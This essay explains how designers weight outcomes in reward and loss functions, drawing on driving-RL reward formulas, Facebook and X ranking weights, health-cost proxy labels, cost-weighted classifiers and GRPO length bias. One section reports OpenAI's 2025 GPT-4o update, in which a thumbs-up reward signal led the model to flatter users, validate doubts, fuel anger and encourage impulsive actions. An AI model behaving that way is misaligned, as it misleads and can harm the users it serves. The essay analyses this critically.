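If *x*₁ is a benefit and *x*₂ is a harm with a negative weight, each unit of harm cancels out |*w*₂|/*w*₁ units of benefit. The delivery robot earned 1 point per parcel and lost 5 per collision, so each collision cancelled out five parcels. A weighted sum keeps this rate constant. The firm might think a second collision in one week is worse than the first, because it suggests something is wrong with the robot, but the formula deducts 5 points each time.

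### Crashing, staying parked and arriving

To see what rates researchers use in practice, Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that apply reinforcement learning to autonomous driving, including every one they could find at a leading robotics or machine learning venue. They picked ten for close study and wrote to the authors about details the papers left out. For each reward function, they tried to estimate the return if the car reaches its destination, drives well until it crashes halfway there, or never leaves its parking space.

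In one of the ten papers, a collision appears to be impossible. These are the estimates for the other nine:

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving among pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Town driving, original CARLA formula | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
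| Town driving, partly by imitation | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving, with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Town driving, along a preset path | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

Each row has its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a row. In seven of the nine rows, a drive certain to end in a crash scores higher than leaving the car parked, though almost anyone would prefer to leave it parked. One of the seven is for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues exempt from real-world safety standards.

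The usual cause is that the car earns points whenever it moves. In the roundabout task, a car travelling at 5 metres per second earns a net 49 points every second, while a collision loses it 10, or about a fifth of a second's driving. The original paper on CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for total collision damage. If Knox and colleagues have the units right, wrecking the car loses only as many points as it earns for 0.02 millimetres of progress.

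These formulas give a car some reason to avoid crashing, because a crash ends the trip and forfeits the points for the rest of it. In most of the seven, arriving scores about twice as much as crashing halfway. The mistake matters when the choice is between driving badly and not driving.

### Kilometres per crash

In the first two rows of the table, staying parked scores better than crashing and worse than arriving. The indifference points of these two formulas therefore show how much risk they accept. With *p* as the probability of arriving, the equation from the delivery robot example becomes

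*p* × *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crash) = *G*(idle)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = [*G*(idle) − *G*(crash)] / [*G*(success) − *G*(crash)]

A probability per trip is hard to compare with human driving, because trips differ in length, so Knox and colleagues convert it to a distance. At the indifference point the car completes *p*/(1 − *p*) trips for every crash, and it also covers half a route before the crash itself. Therefore

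km per crash = (*p*/(1 − *p*) + 0.5) × path length in km

Suppose a reward function gives 10 for arriving, −5 for staying parked and −10 for crashing, on a 1 km route. Driving and staying parked score the same when 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = −5, where *p* is the probability of arriving. This gives *p* = 0.25, or three crashes for every successful trip. If crashes happen halfway along the route on average, the car drives about 0.83 km per crash, a third of a kilometre from completed trips and half a kilometre from the trip that ends in the crash. If the car crashes any less often than that, driving scores higher than staying parked.

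The intersection formula gives *p* ≈ 0.835, or about one crash in six trips. Each trip is only about 20 metres long, so the car may crash every 0.11 km. For driving among pedestrians, *p* is 0.9617 on a 40-metre route, which allows a crash every 1.02 km. (The appendix prints −515.71 as the return for that crash, but the reward formula gives −2,342, which fits the published *p*.)

Knox and colleagues used US statistics to estimate how far various groups of people drive per police-reported collision. The most dangerous group was 16- and 17-year-olds over the legal alcohol limit, at roughly 2,000 km per collision. That estimate assumes their risk is 37 times that of sober drivers of the same age. Even under the strictest of the nine formulas, sending out a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers would score better than not sending it out. Police reports miss minor bumps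 that a simulator may count, but that could hardly explain a factor of 2,000.

The exact figures depend on assumptions about speed, route length and time limits. The intersection paper, for example, gave cars 20 seconds to cross with a clear view and 60 with a blocked one. With 60 seconds, staying parked scores −3 instead of −1, and the acceptable distance per crash drops from 0.11 km to about 0.05 km. A designer could therefore make the formula more tolerant of crashes by extending the time limit, without changing any weight. Knox and colleagues expect their overall findings to hold under other reasonable assumptions, and the gap is wide. On a 1 km route, the original CARLA formula would need a crash penalty of about two million points to match even the drunk teenagers.

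### Rewarding habits instead of results

An untrained car may almost never reach its destination, so a reward for arriving gives it little to learn from. Designers therefore often add rewards for behaviour that they expect to lead to good results, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used it and thought two more were debatable. Some papers reward overtaking or keeping a distance from other vehicles. Others penalize changing lanes, straying from the centre of the lane, turning the steering wheel, or having the turn signal on.

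Most of these reward terms are fair guesses about how good drivers behave, but they have exceptions. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also applies to a car that moves over to give more room to a pedestrian acting unpredictably. Designers' actual goals, such as saving fuel and avoiding collisions, can also conflict, but if the weights are right, using more fuel to avoid a collision produces a better trip overall. A car that gives up safety to keep its steering wheel straight makes a worse trip, even though it gets a higher score.

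Some methods of shaping avoid this problem. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described one that assigns a number Φ(*s*) to every situation *s*, such as minus the distance to the destination, and pays the car for changes in that number:

shaping reward = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here *s*′ is the next situation. Without a discount, the shaping rewards over a run add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), because the terms in between cancel out. A car that drives in a circle therefore gains no shaping reward. If the formula rewarded progress but deducted nothing for going back, the car could collect points by circling forever. When Φ is zero wherever a run can end, shaping adds the same total to every policy from a given start, so the best policy remains the best.

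Knox and colleagues closely studied ten papers, including eight of the 13 with shaping. None of the eight separated its shaping rewards from its real objective or discussed a guarantee of this kind, and only two acknowledged using shaping. One of those two, the paper on the racing game, reported that its cars did not take the best line around the track, partly because the formula rewarded them for staying in the middle.

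### Tuning by trial and error

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used some form of trial and error. The teams wrote a weighted sum, trained a car on it, watched the car drive, and adjusted the weights or the list of outcomes until they were satisfied.

This produces weights that work with one algorithm, in one simulator, after a certain amount of training. The same weights may produce different driving if the algorithm changes or training runs longer, as often happens once researchers have settled on a formula. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair, because the designers tuned the reward to suit one of them. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for shaping rewards that the designers keep separate from the objective. They also accept it when a car's behaviour shows the designers something about what they want,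 for example if a jerky ride reminds them that they forgot to include passenger comfort.

The researchers therefore chose these numbers themselves, and nothing suggests that any of them meant to rate crashing as better than staying parked. They could fairly reply that their formulas were research prototypes. The cars crashed only in simulation, where nobody gets hurt, and a low penalty lets a bad driver keep practising. Knox and colleagues say they do not want to condemn the work, much of which they admire, and their review provides no evidence about the formulas in commercial cars.

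The reply is a good answer to a charge of recklessness but a less convincing defence of how the papers presented their formulas, because a reader could not easily tell which numbers were temporary. Only one of the ten papers thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending a run.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money instead of using arbitrary weights. Some of the prices already exist. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life, which it uses to price small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million. Prices would make the trade-offs easier for outsiders to examine, but designers would still have to decide what to measure. For example, a taxi service could be scored on the share of each route it completes. A service that always drops passengers halfway would then score the same as one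 that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though Knox and colleagues prefer the second.

### Checking a formula against preferences

When they wrote their review, Knox and colleagues knew of no research on how to measure the degree to which a reward function fits what people want. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces such a measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories (records of complete runs), or pairs of gambles between them, and picks the better one. The designer then ranks the same pairs by their expected return under a given reward function and discount factor. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula as

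σ = (*P* − *Q*) / √[(*P* + *Q* + *X*₀)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*₀)]

*P* is the number of pairs on which the person and the formula agree, and *Q* is the number they rank in opposite orders. *X*₀ is the number of pairs that only the formula ties, and *Y*₀ is the number that only the person ties. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement.

Suppose the delivery firm's safety manager compares ten pairs of trips. The reward function ranks eight pairs as she does, reverses one and ties one, so σ = 7/√(10 × 9), or about 0.74. The firm can calculate σ before it trains a robot on the reward function, so the result does not depend on a particular learning algorithm.

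However, the coefficient gives every pair the same weight. A formula that ranks 99 out of 100 pairs as the manager does scores 0.98, even if the pair it ranks differently is a crash and a parked robot. The coefficient is a useful summary, but designers should also look at the disagreements one by one, starting with the pairs people feel most strongly about.

### Facebook's points for likes and anger

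Social media companies use weighted sums to decide which posts to show. The system predicts how likely a user is to respond to a post in various ways, then multiplies each probability by a weight:

score = *w*(like) × *P*(like) + *w*(comment) × *P*(comment) + …

In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour posts that lead to conversations. Its stated purpose, according to Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, was to give people more chances to interact with those they care about. Internal documents that a whistleblower later disclosed contain the weights, which Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, lists as follows:

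| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as "significant" if it had at least five tokens. It multiplied the points by a measure of how close the two people were, such as 0.3 for strangers, so a significant comment from a stranger was worth 9 points.

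Facebook's staff produced the first version of the weights in just over a month, when people were liking, commenting and resharing less. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore reflect two goals that can conflict, giving people interactions they value and keeping them active on the site. Many of the users surveyed put a low value on having their posts reshared, but a plain reshare still scored five times as much as a like.

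Facebook had counted each emoji reaction as five likes since 2017, according to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). It reasoned that choosing an emoji takes slightly more effort than clicking "like" and shows a stronger response. It gave "angry" the same weight as "love". Leaving closeness aside, a post with 1,000 likes would score 1,000. A post with 300 likes, 100 angry reactions and 10 long comments would score 300 + 500 + 300 = 1,100 and rank above it. If anger had a weight of zero, the second post would score 600.

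Angry reactions were rare overall. A 2020 document lists 429 million a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at 5 points each, they would amount to about 3% of the points from likes. But Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news, so the weight most affected some of the worst posts on the site.

Facebook probably did not intend to promote anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticizes the *Washington Post* for suggesting that the company did so because it was good for business, and proposes a headline about new emojis and unintended consequences. That correction is fair about the original choice, but it is a weaker excuse for the next three years, because Merrill and Oremus report that a staff member warned early on that favouring "controversial" posts could promote spam and abuse.

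Facebook reduced the weight of all emoji reactions from 5 to 4 in 2018 and to 1.5 in 2020. In September 2020 it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. Staff had earlier proposed weighting the emotions differently, but the company decided against it. Some employees defended anger as a basic human emotion that might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Equal weights treated an angry reaction as being as good a sign as a loving one, which is a value judgment even if it may have seemed neutral. When staff chose between 0 and 0.5 for anger, they asked the communications team which was "more externally defendable", according to a document that Metz quotes.

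After the change, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity did not fall. This is fairly good evidence that the old weight had done harm without benefiting the company, although it comes from Facebook's own analysts. The evidence on politics is weaker. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the 2018 ranking change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative, but parties have a motive to blame Facebook for their own campaigning.

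Facebook took years to reduce the weight on anger to zero, but it reacted faster when the weights reduced use of the site. In April 2018 it found that the new ranking was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it was using a different balance, with more video, in 11 countries. This difference in speed may be partly because a drop in daily users is easier to measure than harm from angry posts, but it also suggests that, of its two goals, the company put use of the site first.

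Other parts of the formula could cancel out a sensible change. Facebook halved the scores of posts it considered harmful. An average post scored a few hundred, but Merrill and Oremus report that some scored as much as a billion, so even half was enough to put them at the top of the feed.

### The weights X has published

Twitter, now X, released ranking code in 2023. *Engagement Weight Calculator* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with. A reply that the author engaged with therefore counted as much as 150 likes. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Twitter also gave negative feedback a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by marking posts they did not want.

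On 13 August 2026, X updated its public code to include the weights it was using at the time. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a link to a post counted 40 times as much as liking it. X has adjusted the numbers several times since. In *X AI Algorithm Update*, Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, lists 0.708 points for a like and 20 for a copied link, a ratio of about 28. In the same list, a report to moderators subtracts 234 points, as much as 330 likes add. Mick's figures are one person's reading of a large body of code, some of which X has not published.

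Mick also tracks the penalty for "not interested", which rose from 43.2 points in August to 47.52, 52.272, 53.07 and then 55.72. The first two increases are exactly 10%, and the last is 5%. It looks as if someone raised the penalty in round percentages and watched what happened, as the driving researchers did, rather than calculating how bad an unwanted post is.

Reading these weights as a ranking of harms is risky. The penalty is 58.8 points for muting an account and only 31.2 for blocking it, though most people would presumably consider a block more serious. Each weight multiplies a predicted probability, so engineers may set a weight high just because the probability tends to be low.

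Giving an outcome a high weight also encourages people to make content that produces it. X now labels posts that seem written to get replies, and according to X's description of the label, predicted replies to these posts do not count in the ranking. Mick thinks this rule is probably active but cannot confirm it from the public code.

The weights alone do not show whether users like the resulting feed. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts the algorithm chose with a reverse chronological feed and asked users about both. The algorithm showed more emotional posts and more hostility toward political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but it may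 also have shown them more posts from their own political side.

### A thumbs-up signal in ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

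OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness and safety, and gives each a relative weight. One update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a reward signal can change which answers training favours, even if the old signal's weight stays the same. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering answer 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 5 and 9. If the user ratings have weight *w*, the honest answer scores 8 + 5*w* and the flattering one 6 + 9*w*. They tie at *w* = 0.5, and above that, training favours flattery. OpenAI has not published its actual reward weights, so outsiders cannot calculate this threshold for its model.

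OpenAI chose the signal because it is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The company did not intend the flattery, which its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged. Before the release, a few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because its automated evaluations looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Those user tests also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. If users reward flattery, a model that learned to flatter from this feedback will tend to do well in the tests too.

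This causal explanation is plausible but not certain. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and says the memory feature, which lets ChatGPT use details from earlier conversations, sometimes made the effects worse. Neither of its two public accounts describes an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, which would show how much of the flattery that signal caused.

OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. To do that, it has to decide how long to wait before asking users whether they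 are satisfied, and how much weight to give their later answer relative to the thumbs-up they gave at the time.

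## Loss functions and labels: what is predicted and what each error costs

Designers of a model that learns from recorded examples choose a label and a loss function, and these choices are similar to choosing a reward function. The label determines what the model predicts, and the loss function determines how much each kind of error counts. Even a model that predicts the label perfectly is of little use if the label records the wrong thing.

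### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so the systems use risk scores to decide who gets one. Nobody records medical need as a single number, but billing records show what care cost, so developers often train the models that produce these scores to predict a patient's future costs, using cost as a proxy label for need.

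Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used commercial algorithm that scored patients' health risk by predicting their costs and affected millions of patients. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Because access to care is unequal, Black patients tend to cost less than equally sick White patients, so the algorithm scored them as if they needed less. The team calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

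More accurate predictions would not have solved the problem. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but care costs $12,000 a year for one and $8,000 for the other, who has trouble getting appointments. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, it will admit the first patient and turn away the second, even when the model predicts both costs perfectly.

The usual checks would probably have missed this problem too. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the models predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, so comparing their accuracy by race would not have revealed it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would also have passed a conventional validity check, because it reliably measures how much care people use. That measure would suit an insurer planning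 next year's budget, but it was the wrong label for a programme meant to find people who need help.

Obermeyer and colleagues showed that switching to a more direct measure of medical need can make the selection fairer and more accurate. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they later developed a corrected algorithm. The figure of 46.5% assumes that the disparity disappears completely, so any particular new label may achieve less. A new label is usually also a proxy. For example, a count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed conditions, and people who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses.

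Choosing a better label also requires deciding what the programme is for. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes the aim as finding the patients who would benefit most from extra care. These patients may not be the sickest, because some very sick people already get all the care that could help them.

The original evidence comes from one algorithm at one academic medical center, a limit that Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledged, so the percentages may differ elsewhere. Later researchers have used the case to look for ways to catch a bad label early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares three possible labels (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) in a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data. It reports that this sample was enough to identify the least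 biased of the three. A hospital could therefore test its label before building the full system, provided someone has thought of a better label to compare it with.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to examine which risk factors a model should use. When the label is biased, giving a model more information can make its selections worse. Suppose developers add each patient's distance from the nearest hospital. People who live far away may go less often, so including distance could improve predictions of cost while lowering these patients' scores, even when they are just as ill as patients who live nearby.

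### What each error costs

After choosing a label, designers have to decide how to handle uncertain cases. Suppose a model uses a chest X-ray to estimate the probability *q* that a patient has pneumonia. A false positive (reporting pneumonia in a healthy patient) has a cost C_FP, and a false negative (missing a real case) has a cost C_FN. Correct reports have no cost.

Reporting pneumonia is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − *q*) × C_FP. Reporting no pneumonia has an expected cost of *q* × C_FN. Reporting pneumonia is therefore at least as good when

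(1 − *q*) × C_FP ≤ *q* × C_FN

Solving for *q* gives the decision threshold:

*q* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) consider a case where a false positive has a loss of 1 and a false negative has a loss of 99. The model should then report pneumonia when its probability exceeds 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01, a kind of threshold they trace to a 2001 paper by Charles Elkan. For a patient with a 3% chance of pneumonia, reporting it has an expected loss of 0.97, while not reporting it has an expected loss of 0.03 × 99 = 2.97. The model should therefore report pneumonia even though the patient almost certainly doesn't have it.

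Many classifiers pick the more likely answer, which with two classes means a threshold of 0.5. That threshold is right only if both kinds of error are equally bad. Anyone who knows a system's threshold *t* for predicting the positive class can calculate the judgment that would justify it, which is that a false negative is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false positive.

| Threshold | Cost of a miss, in false alarms |
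|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 99 |

The delivery robot's penalties are 10 for missing a pedestrian and 1 for stopping for a shadow, so it should stop whenever the probability of a person is above 1/11, or about 9%. A student can use the same arithmetic to decide when to guess on a test that deducts points for wrong answers.

The formula requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 3% of the patients to whom the model gives a 3% chance of pneumonia have it. It also assumes that the hundredth false alarm does as much harm as the first. Among patients just above a threshold of 0.01, about 99 in 100 are healthy, and doctors who see that many false alarms may start ignoring them. Where places are limited, as in the extra-care programme, the number of places sets the threshold. Whoever decides the budget therefore also decides how many people in need the programme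 will miss.

### Whose errors count

A loss function usually averages errors over everyone in the data. Suppose 90% of the people a system serves belong to one group and 10% to another, and the designers must choose between two models.

| | Error rate, larger group | Error rate, smaller group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 20% | 3.8% |
| Model B | 4% | 6% | 4.2% |

Model A's average error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, and model B's is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 6% = 4.2%, so averaging picks A. A worst-group rule, which compares the models by their highest group error rate, picks B because 6% is lower than 20%.

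Among 10,000 people, model A makes 380 errors and model B makes 420. Switching from A to B removes 140 errors from the smaller group and adds 180 to the larger group. Someone who considers an error in the smaller group about 1.3 times as bad as one in the larger group would be indifferent between the models, since 180/140 ≈ 1.29. This implied trade-off resembles those in reward functions, but it is between people.

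Averaging errors over everyone is reasonable in one respect, because a person who did not know her group and cared only about her own chance of an error would choose the model with the lowest average error. But people do know their group, and members of a small group may get the worse error rate from one system after another. An error can also do more harm to one group than to another, for example if the smaller group consists of wheelchair users who cannot quickly move out of a robot's way.

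The worst-group rule can add many errors for a small benefit. It would select a model C with a 5.9% error rate in each group over B, even though, among 10,000 people, C makes 171 more errors in the larger group and only one fewer in the smaller group. Designers can compromise by giving the smaller group's errors extra weight. They also have to decide which groups to compare, and with very small groups, a few unlucky test cases can determine which group appears to do worst.

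Developers who train a language model on many people's preferences apply an aggregation rule to the ratings. If they give every rating equal weight, a large group of raters can outvote a small one even on questions that matter much more to the small group.

### Applying the weights during or after training

Once designers agree on how heavily to weight each kind of error, they still have to decide where to apply the weights. The common practice is to put them into the loss function, so that training penalizes a missed case of pneumonia, for example, 99 times as heavily as other errors. Designers can also train the model without weights and adjust its predictions afterwards. Autor and colleagues found that weighting the loss function gave worse results than adjusting the predictions, even when they judged the results by the weighted loss.

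The loss function in their experiments is cross-entropy, a standard choice for classifiers. For an example whose true class is *y*, it is

loss = −*w*ᵧ × log(*p*ᵧ)

where *p*ᵧ is the probability that the model gave to the true class and *w*ᵧ is that class's weight. With equal weights, a model minimizes its expected loss by reporting the true probabilities. With unequal weights, the best prediction exaggerates the heavily weighted class. If *q*ᵧ is the true probability of class *y*, the best prediction is

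*p*ᵧ = *w*ᵧ*q*ᵧ / (the sum of *w* × *q* over all classes)

Engineers can use the same formula to adjust an unweighted model after training. With two classes and a weight of 99 on pneumonia, a true probability of 1% becomes 0.99/(0.99 + 0.99), or 50%, so picking the more likely class after the adjustment is the same as applying the threshold of 0.01 to the unadjusted probability.

Autor and colleagues tested both approaches on chest X-rays and on photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections with 10 and 100 classes. Each of the 91,324 X-rays was labeled with either one disease or "no finding". In most tests, they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other, and in one they weighted every X-ray class by its rarity. They scaled the weights so that both approaches started with the same expected loss, and trained each model five times.

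| Class with extra weight | Weighted loss, weights in training | Weighted loss, weights afterwards | Reduction in loss | Gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 6.96% | 5.82% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.49% | 0.00% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.40% | 0.00% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.22% | 2.25% |
| All X-ray classes, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.73% | 4.00% |
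| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.10% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.94% |

Applying the weights after training gave a lower average loss than applying them during training in every case. In every case except infiltration (abnormal material in the lung tissue), the worst of the five runs with weights applied after training beat the best run with weights applied during training. The large percentage differences for photographs are small in absolute terms because the losses were already tiny.

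The utility column measures final decisions, crediting each correct classification by its class's weight. The gains in utility are mostly smaller, and two are zero, because an improved probability often leads to the same decision. They are also less certain. Pneumonia makes up about 0.3% of the X-rays, so the test set probably contained only around 55 cases, and a few of them could noticeably change the result.

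To explain the results, Autor and colleagues describe a classifier as if it did two jobs. The first, learning, extracts information from the image about how likely each class is. The second, choosing, turns that information into a prediction. They do not claim that the model literally works in two steps.

The weights encourage the right choices, but they can reduce the benefit of learning to tell cases apart. Suppose some X-rays have a 30% chance of showing pneumonia and an equal number have a 60% chance. Without weights, the best predictions are 30% and 60%. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia, the best predictions are about 97.7% and 99.3%, so the model loses little by treating the two kinds of X-ray alike. If both sets of weights add up to the same total, learning to tell the two kinds apart reduces the weighted loss by less than a twentieth as much as the unweighted loss. If only pneumonia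 has any weight, a model can reach zero loss by always predicting pneumonia.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the effect reverses at extreme probabilities, where weighted training can encourage finer distinctions. Many chest X-rays may have very low probabilities of pneumonia, since most show none. Noise could also have contributed, because the training set contained only about 190 pneumonia images and the weighted loss counted each of them 99 times. The experiments therefore support the finding that weighted training did worse more strongly than they support this explanation for it.

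The result is also narrow in scope. Deleting the weights without then adjusting the predictions would be a mistake, because this did worse on the weighted loss than weighted training. Earlier work on X-rays with only two classes found a much smaller difference, and other researchers had found that it mattered little whether errors were weighted during or after training.

Where to apply a weight is thus a technical question that engineers can settle by trying both methods. The experiments provide no evidence about whether a missed case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, or only 20 times. But if the weight is applied after training, a hospital that disagrees with the figure of 99 can change it without retraining the model.

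### Why some training favours long wrong answers

A less visible kind of weighting occurs in the training of reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem before answering. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model answers the same question several times, and an automatic checker typically gives each answer a reward *R* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Leaving aside some safeguards, the weight on each token is

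(*R* − group average) / (group standard deviation × number of tokens in the answer)

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO's divisions by answer length and by the standard deviation of rewards both bias the result. If half the answers to a question are right, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. A wrong answer of 100 tokens then gets a weight of −0.01 per token, and a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets −0.001, so training discourages each token of the long answer a tenth as strongly. Among right answers, the short ones get the larger boost per token. GRPO therefore favours short answers when the model is right and long ones when it is wrong, and the second effect seems to have been unintended.

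Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source packages for PPO, an older training method, and some of this code predates GRPO. They suspect programmers carried it over from the earlier stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. All blocks of text have the same length at that stage, so dividing by length does not favour any of them.

The size of the effect is harder to establish. Liu and colleagues trained a small model with GRPO and with their variant, Dr. GRPO, which removes both divisions. Answers kept getting longer under GRPO even as improvement slowed. The model trained with Dr. GRPO reasoned about as well and gave substantially shorter wrong answers on test questions, but they show the difference in length only in graphs.

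The paper does give average lengths for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model. Its wrong answers averaged 8,206 characters and its right answers 4,965. Before reinforcement learning, the averages were 1,039 and 621. Wrong answers were about 1.7 times as long as right ones both before and after, so the later figures alone are not strong evidence of the bias. Liu and colleagues suggest that harder questions lead to both longer answers and more mistakes.

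Other evidence is mixed. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler training method produced longer answers when it used wrong answers as well as right ones, which fits the explanation. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones in a small model trained with GRPO's averaging, but harder questions could also explain that. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO, where the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance in each step, but more in a later method called GSPO. The direction of the bias follows from the formula, but how much it matters in practice probably depends on the model and the rest of the training method.

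Some developers have changed the formula anyway. The training method for *Olmo 3* (2025), a released language model, averages over all the tokens in a batch and leaves out the standard deviation. However, *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that averaging over tokens has its own bias. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens has ten times the total weight of a right answer of 100 tokens. Designers have to choose whether to give equal weight to each answer, each token or each question.

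These choices often have little effect on accuracy. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They found similar results whether they divided by the standard deviation of each question's rewards, by that of the whole batch, or not at all. In a much smaller experiment, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 for two runs of Dr. GRPO and 0.526 for GRPO, differences no larger than the usual variation between runs.

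Comparing only accuracy can make a harmful setting look harmless, though. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes models that learned to forecast events by giving probabilities. Dividing by the standard deviation made the probabilities too extreme, but the models still picked the correct outcome about as often.

Removing the division by the standard deviation can also cause problems. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as reducing bias but making training updates noisier. *GDPO* (2026) reports an experiment in which models learned to use software tools with separate rewards for correctness and format. Models trained with GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time. Without the division, that fell to 0%, although average accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point.

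The standard deviation also affects which questions count most. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the standard deviation of its rewards is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Dividing by it gives each small improvement in *p* a weight of

1 / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the average reward for its group of answers to the same question, then dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the division multiplies that question's weight in training by about 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). This factor is 2 for a question the model gets right half the time and about 4.6 for one it gets right 5% or 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the division changes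 the goal of training. Without it, training maximizes the average of *p* over all questions. With it, and when the groups are very large, training maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √*p*.

Using success rates from 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that the division raises the share of training devoted to very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. That calculation assumes a very large group of answers per question. In a simulation with eight answers per question, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. The simulation did not train a language model. It represented each problem by a single adjustable probability, so it left out anything a model learns from one problem that helps with another.

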